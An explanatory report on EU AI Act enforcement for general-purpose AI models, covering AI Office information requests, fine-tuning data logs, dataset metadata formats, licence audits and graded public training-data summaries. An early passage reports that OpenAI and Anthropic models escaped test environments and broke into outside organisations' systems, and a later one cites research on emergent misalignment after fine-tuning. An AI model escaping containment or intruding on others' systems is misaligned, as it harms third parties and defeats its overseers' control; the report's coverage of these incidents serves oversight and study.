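The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler took the letters, titled "Simple request for information", as a sign that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation written and either to have signed the Code or to be complying in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

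Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Accounts of what the requests covered differ. Nemko, a testing and certification company, says the requests to the 30 companies concerned copyright, including the public summary of training content, and that security questions to advanced laboratories were a separate set. If Nemko is right, the first large round of requests may have been more about what providers must publish than about the confidential form.

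The AI Office can also learn of problems from other people through three confidential channels, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and downstream providers can use a separate channel to report the companies whose models they build on. The third channel, a complaint tool, is open to anyone, but the Commission describes it as covering providers of AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than providers of models. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source for checking the form, since usually only someone who worked on the model would recognize a false statement about its training data.

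The AI Office has few people to follow up. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office as a whole to monitor AI companies. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

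The first serious test of the powers came from incidents that no field in the form covers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who works on AI policy, complained that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI incident "from a corporate blog".

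In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. It later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare.

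*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both companies' models had escaped during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

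In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

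## Logs of fine-tuning data

A provider can answer the AI Office's questions about training data only if someone kept records, such as a dataset log, during training. Logs are most practical for fine-tuning, where a developer may use only a few thousand examples and usually chose or made them all. Even a small firm can therefore log all its own fine-tuning data.

### From datasheets to logs

Gebru and colleagues sorted their questions for dataset creators into seven groups that roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life. A fine-tuning data log addresses similar topics for a particular training run.

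| Datasheet group | Typical questions | What a log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset, and who paid? | Why the developer added it to this run |
| Composition | What does it contain? Could a reader identify anyone in it? | The exact version and hash of each file, and its share in the mix |
| Collection process | How and when did the creators collect the data? Did people consent, and can they withdraw consent? | The date on which the developer obtained its copy, and from where |
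| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change? Did they keep the raw data? | The developer's own filters, annotators and instructions |
| Uses | Which tasks suit the dataset, and which do not? | The training run and the resulting model version |
| Distribution | Under what licence do the creators share it? | A copy of the terms on the day the developer obtained the data |
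| Maintenance | Who corrects errors? Do old versions remain available? | Which runs used the old version |

Each entry in a developer's fine-tuning log links a version of a dataset, on a given date, to a training run and the resulting model version. The developer can then trace a faulty file to every model trained on it, or a faulty model back to its files. A datasheet does not show which models were trained on a dataset, because any number of developers may use it. The draft NIST templates from Amironesei and Dunietz cover part of what a log records. They recommend a separate entry for each use of a dataset in a model, but the entry gives the stage of training rather than the individual run.

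When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section. The researchers spread them through the other sections and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. Factual wording is also better in a log. The entry "customers accepted the terms of March 2025" is more useful than "lawful" because a lawyer can check it later.

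The log needs separate fields for source and licence because the stated licence may be false. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence. The paper also describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A developer may therefore need to show where it got a file, regardless of its stated licence.

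Someone can overwrite a file without changing its version number, but a cryptographic hash would reveal the change. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, and altering a single comma in the file produces a very different code.

The remaining fields help explain why a model behaves as it does. A filter for rude language might also remove most complaints, so the log should state how many examples each filter removed. The instructions given to annotators, the people who write or label examples, can shape the model as much as the examples do. If the instructions favour answers that avoid offering refunds, the model may learn to avoid offering them too. For synthetic data, the log should include the prompts, which have a similar role, and the name and version of the model that generated the data. That model may pass on its own errors, and its maker may restrict the use of its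 output.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to assist its customer-service staff. It trains the model on 12,000 customer-service dialogues, 30,000 synthetic examples and 5,000 examples of refusals, which teach the model to turn down requests such as revealing another customer's order. The firm's log might contain these entries, with the hashes shortened.

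| Field | Dialogues | Synthetic examples | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | dialogues-1 | synthetic-1 | refusals-1 |
| Source | Help desk: 9,000 web chats and 3,000 transcripts of phone calls | A language model, prompted with 400 examples from dialogues-1 | Four contractors |
| Licence or consent | Customers accepted the terms of March 2025, which mention AI training | The generator's terms of use, copy saved 6 July 2026 | Contract gives the firm all rights |
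| Collection date | January to June 2026 | 6 to 8 July 2026 | 13 to 17 July 2026 |
| SHA-256 hash | 5e0c…91ab | a7f2…03dd | 18b9…c64e |
| Filters | Delete duplicates (610 examples); mask long strings of digits (2,204 examples) | Delete examples that repeat a dialogue word for word (1,120 examples) | None |
| Annotators and instructions | Two support staff chose well-handled conversations; guide 2 | No annotators; prompt file 3 | The contractors wrote requests and refusals; guide 1 |
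| Generator | None | Model name, version and settings | None |
| Share of examples | 26% | 64% | 11% |

The log must state the unit used to measure shares of the mix. Refusals make up 11% of the examples, but if the average dialogue has 800 tokens, the average synthetic example 300 and the average refusal 100, refusals make up less than 3% of the text. If the firm trains on the refusals twice and everything else once, refusals make up 19% of the training examples, counting repeats.

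A second table covers the training runs. The firm trained four versions of its assistant in 2026, two of them with an expanded set of refusals called refusals-2.

| Run | Date | Starting model | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 August | Open-weight model | dialogues-1, synthetic-1, refusals-1 | Assistant 1.0 |
| 2 | 17 August | Open-weight model | synthetic-1, refusals-1 | Assistant 1.1 |
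| 3 | 31 August | Assistant 1.0 | refusals-2 | Assistant 1.2 |
| 4 | 14 September | Open-weight model | refusals-2 | Assistant 1.3 |

In October, an employee notices customers' phone numbers in the transcripts of phone calls. The filter had looked for digits, but the transcription software had written the numbers out as words. The firm can now trace the problem in four steps:

1. Find the dataset that contains the transcripts, which is dialogues-1.
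2. Find any dataset made from it. The generator received 400 of the dialogues, so synthetic-1 may contain phone numbers too.
3. Find the runs that used either dataset. These are runs 1 and 2, which produced Assistant 1.0 and 1.1.
4. Find any run that started from one of those models. Run 3 started from Assistant 1.0 and produced Assistant 1.2.

Three of the four versions may be affected, and Assistant 1.3 is not. If the firm had searched only for runs that used dialogues-1, it would have found Assistant 1.0 and missed the other two.

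The three versions differ in how likely they are to reveal a phone number. The firm can search synthetic-1 for the numbers, and if it finds none, Assistant 1.1 is probably safe. Assistant 1.0 was trained directly on the transcripts, and Assistant 1.2 inherited what Assistant 1.0 learned. The log cannot show whether either model memorised a number, so the firm has to test both by trying to make them reveal the numbers it found. It can then correct the filter, save the cleaned file as dialogues-2 with a new hash, and retrain. The law may also require other steps.

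Without the log, the firm would know that the transcripts were faulty but not which models had learned from them. Assistant 1.1 would look safe, since nobody trained it on the dialogues. The firm could prompt each model, but failing to extract a number would not prove that the number was absent from the training data. It would have to withdraw all four versions or guess which ones were affected.

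### Formats that software can read

A spreadsheet is enough to log the fine-tuning data for four training runs. A company with hundreds of datasets needs a format that software can search, and its customers may want one that their own tools can read.

*Croissant* (2024) presents a format of the same name for describing datasets. It builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. Version 1.1, set out in the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from the AI industry consortium MLCommons, requires a name, description, licence, creator, publication date, web address and list of files. MLCommons recommends a version number but does not require it, and strongly recommends hashes for datasets that have a version number.

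Version 1.1 added ways to record provenance. The firm could record that synthetic-1 derives from dialogues-1, along with which process produced synthetic-1 and who ran that process. It could also name the annotator responsible for a single label. It could record conditions of use in codes that software can check, but people can enter the wrong code. One example in the specification is described as permitting general research but contains the code for health or medical research.

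MLCommons (2026) reported in February that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata. Repositories such as Hugging Face embed the metadata, so the total does not measure how many creators have recorded where their data came from. A firm that cannot upload confidential dialogues to such a site could use software like that described in *Croissant Baker* (2026), which writes the metadata for restricted datasets, though users must still supply the entries on responsible use.

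Croissant covers datasets, so the firm would have to record its training runs and models in another format. It could use a bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI.

SPDX (2024) can describe models and datasets alongside ordinary software. Its *Dataset* page requires two licence entries for every dataset: the declared licence, which the publisher states, and the concluded licence, which the person preparing the document believes applies. A firm that discovers a false label can therefore record both the label and its own finding. SPDX is much less precise about personal data. One field, *useSensitivePersonalInformation*, records whether sensitive personal information is involved in training a model or could be involved in using it, but a "yes" does not identify the file at fault.

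CycloneDX comes closest to the firm's table of runs. In one of its examples, the entry for a speech model gives the name and version of the earlier model it is based on, and points to the training dataset. The entry also links to a file on how its developers made that earlier model. Software could use entries like this to trace Assistant 1.2 back to Assistant 1.0 and then to dialogues-1. Ecma, an international standards body, adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard in December 2025 (Ecma, 2025).

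### What audits of dataset records found

Many developers fine-tune on downloaded datasets and copy the publisher's description into their own records. The most detailed check of such descriptions is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licence information on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and elsewhere. They looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and recorded whether it allowed commercial use. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

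GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The researchers searched for the licences themselves, which left only 31% without one. They judged the sites' licence information too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code.

The paper also reports that 66% of Hugging Face licences were in the wrong category. Most of these licences were missing rather than false. Hugging Face's category differed from the researchers' for 1,203 datasets, and the site gave no licence for 894 of them.

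The counts are more worrying for a firm that relies on a label permitting commercial use. Hugging Face had such a label on 462 of the datasets, and the researchers agreed with it for only 176 (38%). They found no licence for the data in 164 cases, and in the other 122 the datasets' creators had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

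These results depend partly on how Mahari and colleagues treated synthetic data. They counted OpenAI's terms of use, which prohibit developing competing models with its output, as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that the terms are a contract and may not bind someone who downloads data that another person generated. The firm's log avoids this problem by recording the generator's actual terms.

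Later audits followed licences from datasets through models to finished applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues started from records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models and traced 232,270 chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application. They found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Where all three items had licences, the application had the same type of licence as the dataset in 95.1% of cases for permissive licences, but in only 4.7% for share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to keep the same terms.

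The 62.3% is a share of chains rather than datasets, and a few popular datasets appear in thousands of chains. ImageNet-1K, a collection of images with no declared licence, reaches 1,709 applications. Many developers would have chosen a permissive licence for their application anyway, so the 95.1% does not show that they carefully preserve such licences. A lost label does not always mean that someone broke the law, because US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. The audit covers only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face whose developers name their training datasets.

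A dataset may be labelled with the correct licence but not include the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets they checked lacked the full text. Permissive licences usually require anyone who redistributes a work to include that text, so a developer should save a copy in its log if one is available.

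*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators documented the uses of their datasets most fully, and the collection and processing least. Details of collection and processing are also the hardest to recover later.

### Why safety tests belong beside the log

Readers can't tell how a model will behave from even a complete and accurate log. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Someone reading a list of the training files would have expected insecure code but probably not the harmful answers.

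The safety results for an open-weight model may not hold after fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template which states that safety findings apply only to the exact release tested and recommends new tests after any fine-tuning, even when the changes seem minor.

The firm should run the same tests on the open-weight model and on each version of its assistant, and link the dated results to the training run. The tests should include some questions unrelated to customer service. The log helps to explain the results. Runs 1 and 2 started from the same model and differed only in the dialogues, so if Assistant 1.0 gives more harmful answers than Assistant 1.1, the firm should examine the dialogues first. The difference could also be due to chance, which the firm can check by repeating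 both runs.

### What a log cannot prove

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the list of files is complete. If an employee added 2,000 of a competitor's chats to run 1 without logging them, all three hashes would still match.

The firm can reduce the risk of accidental omissions by having its training software record the hash of every file it opens. This does not prevent deliberate omissions, because whoever controls the software can change it. The NIST templates have an optional field for a digitally signed list of hashes, but a signature shows only who vouched for the list.

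An auditor with access to the data could also repeat the training. With 8 billion parameters and 19 million tokens, run 1 needed about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb for training compute. A single modern data-centre chip can perform that many operations within hours. If the new model behaved very differently from Assistant 1.0, the auditor would have reason to suspect missing data or settings. Small differences would be weak evidence, since repeated runs rarely produce identical models.

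Even with a careful log, the firm will not know what data the open-weight model was trained on. It can record that model's name, version and hash, and link to any public summary of the training data. If Assistant 1.3 outputs a stranger's address that appears in none of the firm's files, the address probably came from the open-weight model's original training data, but the firm cannot confirm that. The firm also does not know what data the generator was trained on, and the generator may have copied parts of that data into the synthetic examples.

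Logs can also create the risks they are meant to control. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation work can copy sensitive data to less secure places, or collect enough information for staff to identify people without permission. Logs can expose annotators too. MLCommons' example of provenance for single labels includes each annotator's gender and age. The firm can refer to annotators by code and store the key separately.

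The firm should hash whole files rather than single phone numbers, because a computer can quickly recover a hashed number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. The firm can then delete the faulty transcripts and keep the hash of dialogues-1 to show which file went into run 1 without storing the customers' numbers.

Prompts, filters and the proportions of the mix may be trade secrets, since a competitor could use them to build a similar assistant. Gebru and colleagues recognised that datasheets may also accidentally reveal proprietary information. The firm could give customers the sources and licences and keep its prompts private, but customers could not then check how it made 64% of the examples.

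## Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. A newspaper that suspects a company of training a model on its articles can read this summary, but not the company's Model Documentation Form, which is confidential. Unlike the form, the template for the summary is compulsory, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

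The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts rightsholders first among the intended readers, because they need to know what data a company trained on before they can enforce their rights. The summary should also help people protect their personal data, help downstream providers judge how diverse the data are, and help researchers study the risks. It has to cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not have to cover documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

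### The three parts of the template

In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, and describes the training data as a whole. It ticks one of three size ranges for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The provider also lists the types of content, such as news articles or source code, the languages, and the month it last collected data.

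The size ranges reveal little about how much data was used. The upper limit of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared the summaries of 11 models in July 2026 and found Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3 all in the top range, although SmolLM3 is a small open model with 3 billion parameters. Open Future, a European policy organisation that had drafted its own template, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticises the AI Office for settling for approximate ranges.

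The second part is a list of data sources. The amount of detail varies with the source.

| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video | Who licensed the data, and what they contain |
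| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known; a general description of the others | The names of datasets that are not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; the dates of collection; the kinds of site; a list of the largest domains | The other domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
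| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that generated the data; information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones | The prompts, and how much data they produced |
| Other sources, such as books it scanned or examples written by people | A description in prose | Names and amounts |

A crawler is a program that visits websites automatically and copies their pages. The provider has to state whether its crawlers respect paywalls, passwords and robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid.

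In the third part, which covers data processing, the provider must describe how it identified and respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. EU copyright law allows companies to mine text and data unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to do so. The provider must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but it does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable.

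### Which datasets and websites a provider must name

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used, measured after filtering. A provider therefore never has to name more than 33 public datasets of any one kind. If its public text datasets total 5 trillion tokens, it must name any that exceed 150 billion. It could leave Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, unnamed, because Books3 would contain only about 20 to 30 billion tokens if the average book has 100,000 to 150,000. The European Commission forbids splitting a dataset to stay below the limit, but it applies the same limit to datasets of doubtful legality.

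For scraped websites, the provider ranks all the domains (the main part of a web address, such as example.com) by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. A small or medium-sized firm lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each scraped 2 million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small firm would list 1,000. A small firm that scraped 8,000 domains would list 400. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule.

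The rule helps the owners of large websites most. A photographer's own site, with a few hundred pictures, is unlikely to reach the top 10%. A big image-sharing platform where the photographer posts pictures may well be listed, but the list will not show whose pictures the company took. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but providers may refuse.

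The rule also covers only data that a provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset. A provider that took all its web pages from Common Crawl would have to name the archive but not any of the domains in it.

### Trade secrets, updates and deadlines

The recitals of the AI Act, which explain the purpose of its articles, call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". To accommodate trade secrets, the Commission requires the most detail where secrecy matters least. Providers must name large public datasets, which are open to anyone, but can keep licensed data almost entirely private, on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know their work is being used. This reasoning is less convincing when a publisher or collecting society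 signed on behalf of thousands of authors, some of whom may not know.

Providers never have to disclose how much each source contributed. As Maynard points out, a company that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the summaries probably don't threaten any real secrets, because the large developers all pre-train on roughly the same public data and their lists of domains would be nearly identical. Nobody can test this until companies publish the lists. Either way, the template leaves out the proportions of the data mix and the prompts for synthetic data, which are more likely to be secret.

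A provider must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary significantly. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become the provider of the result must name the original model, but needs to describe only the data it added. Readers then depend on the original developer's summary for the rest, and that summary may not exist yet.

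For models on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps if the information is no longer available or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must state and justify each gap. The duty applied to newer models immediately, a year before the AI Office could enforce it.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular book or photograph. A summary can at most suggest to rightsholders that their work may have been used. They still have to prove in a national court that the provider used it and infringed their rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

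### The first five documents

The largest developers ignored the template at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's third series of models followed before the end of 2025. Open Future found that each company had published only a short passage about its training data. Google's passage listed categories much like those in the template, such as crawled, licensed and synthetic data, with almost nothing about their contents.

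In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found just four summaries in January 2026, covering the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model family, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Bielik from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. The researchers also assessed a data sheet for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

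They judged each document on 242 metrics, of which 54 concern the general information in the first part and 46 concern scraping. A scorer gives each metric 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies that score by the metric's weight. The *Methodology* from the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, gives weights from 1 to 25. If a section had only two metrics, with weights of 25 and 1, a document that satisfied only the heavier one would score 25/26, or 96%.

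Each document gets a transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combines accessibility and how easily the intended readers can understand the document. The researchers convert these scores to letter grades. An A+ requires 95%, an A 90%, a B+ 80%, a B 75%, a C+ 60%, a C 50%, a D+ 40% and a D 25%.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
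|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The faults in the four labelled summaries were mostly easy to fix. Hugging Face put the names of the models that generated its synthetic data in the wrong field, and SpeakLeash sent readers to research papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft's document had more serious problems. It omitted most of the questions about user data, and answered one question about its sources with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so its summary is not due until August 2027.

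### More summaries, with lower grades

AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries of training data by August 7, 2026, and judged that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the Lab had graded, and 46 models without one.

| Developer | Graded summaries | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
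|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+, B+ | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | B, C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, except for one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+, except for one D | 0 |
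| Microsoft | 8 | C+, except for one D | C to F | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Only 15 of the 64 graded summaries earned an A or a B for transparency, and 11 did for usefulness. Most of these came from small developers or open projects. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have never scored higher than C+ on either measure.

The numbers of summaries and missing models can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and some of the 80 were not due yet. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 summaries that the Lab is still grading, including those for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023.

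The count of 46 could be too high, because it includes any model whose summary the AI Accountability Lab missed. It could also be too low, because neither list includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon or any model from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot or Xiaomi. In August the Lab complained that it had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs.

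Maynard suggested that the companies without summaries in July 2026 were mostly relying on the 2027 deadline. That cannot explain Claude Fable 5, one of Maynard's examples, because Anthropic released it in June 2026. The Lab has since graded a summary for that model.

### How far to trust the grades

A C does not mean that a company broke the law. The template has optional fields for extra information, and Blankvoort and colleagues score them as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. A provider that completes every required field perfectly and adds nothing will therefore lose marks. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers judged that four of the first five documents clearly met the Act's standard and that Phi-4's failed. Their reading of the law does not bind the AI Office or a court.

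The grades also depend on a few people's judgement. One researcher scored each of the first five documents, and another went through the results with the scorer. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second researcher could see the first's scores and did not score the documents separately. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and acknowledge that they did not involve rightsholders, providers or regulators.

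The AI Accountability Lab says its biggest difficulty is finding the summaries, yet the metric for whether a document is easy to find has the lowest possible weight, 1. A company could hide a good summary and lose only a few marks, including those for not publishing it alongside the model.

Developers that scrape nothing have an advantage because they answer "no" to the first question about scraping, and the scorer disregards the questions that no longer apply. Apertus, SmolLM3 and Bria 3.2 got 100% for transparency in that section. Bielik's summary had more to assess there, and got 84% for transparency and 51% for usefulness. Large laboratories usually have scraped, licensed and user data to describe, so they have more chances to lose marks.

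The size of this advantage depends on how the researchers combine the section scores. Their paper describes the final score as an average of these, which would give a section with one easy "no" as much influence as a section with dozens of answers. The AI Accountability Lab instead describes it as all the points earned divided by all the points available, so an easy "no" counts for less. The published figures fit the Lab's description better, since a plain average of the eight section scores for Apertus is 95.2%, an A+, but its published score is 92.9%.

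The advantage cannot explain the gap between Apertus and Phi-4. Phi-4 did about as well as the others on general information, scoring 71% for transparency against 70% for Bria 3.2. It fell behind on data sources, scoring 4% for public datasets and 0% for scraping and user data. A clear "no" would have earned marks if it was true. But small differences, such as between a C and a C+, could easily come from the choice of weights or one scorer's opinion.

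A summary can get a high grade and still be false, because the scorers assume that its answers are correct unless they contradict one another or someone later disproves them. Maynard notes that no outsider audits the summaries, so when a company denies using crawlers or user data, nobody has confirmed the denial.

### What the summaries leave out

With a complete summary, the newspaper could search for evidence in three places. It could look for its domain on the provider's list, check its own server's records for visits from the provider's crawler, and look up its articles in the edition of Common Crawl that the provider used. In August the AI Accountability Lab found gaps that obstruct all three searches:

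- No provider had listed the domains it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary does not identify any websites that would help to test the claim.
- Some companies, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. A website's owner then cannot look for past visits or block that crawler in future.
- Most providers said they had used Common Crawl without saying which version. Common Crawl publishes new collections regularly, so the newspaper would not know which ones to search.

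Some summaries are also vague or incomplete. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did so for the model being described. Anthropic gave a date up to which it had collected "some data". xAI's section on illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material.

The Lab found several summaries only by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Google published one document for a family of models, although the models differ in important ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, which revealed differences between them.

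OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, which share a model card with it. The template allows one summary to cover several models if it names them all and its content would be the same for each. If the three models share their training data, OpenAI could cover Sol and Terra by adding their names to Luna's summary. In December the Lab still listed Sol and Terra as lacking summaries.

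The summaries contain some useful answers. Maynard found the question about user data the most revealing because OpenAI and Meta answered yes, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answered no.

Companies have said little in public about the gaps. Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements, and that Mistral did not reply. By late August, OpenAI was saying it published its summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

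On August 26, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers to contact developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The article supports Nemko's account that the first large round of requests concerned copyright.

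Even complete summaries might not help many people. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules like these to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office test the template's fields with the people who are supposed to use them, and collect all the summaries on one website, which would at least save the newspaper from having to search for them.

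### California's AB 2013

California enacted a similar law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The statute lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected the data, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, so it already applies to many older models whose EU summaries aren't due until 2027.

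The two laws differ in what they require developers to disclose to rightsholders. California requires developers to state whether their datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. The EU template does not require this for the training data as a whole, but it does require a list of scraped domains, which California does not. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on a particular drawing. The summary might name a dataset and its collection dates, which the illustrator could follow up, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

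PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their first disclosures, had described their training data only broadly and left out details of individual datasets. Both companies seem to have relied on the term "high-level", much as the EU's providers can rely on "summary".

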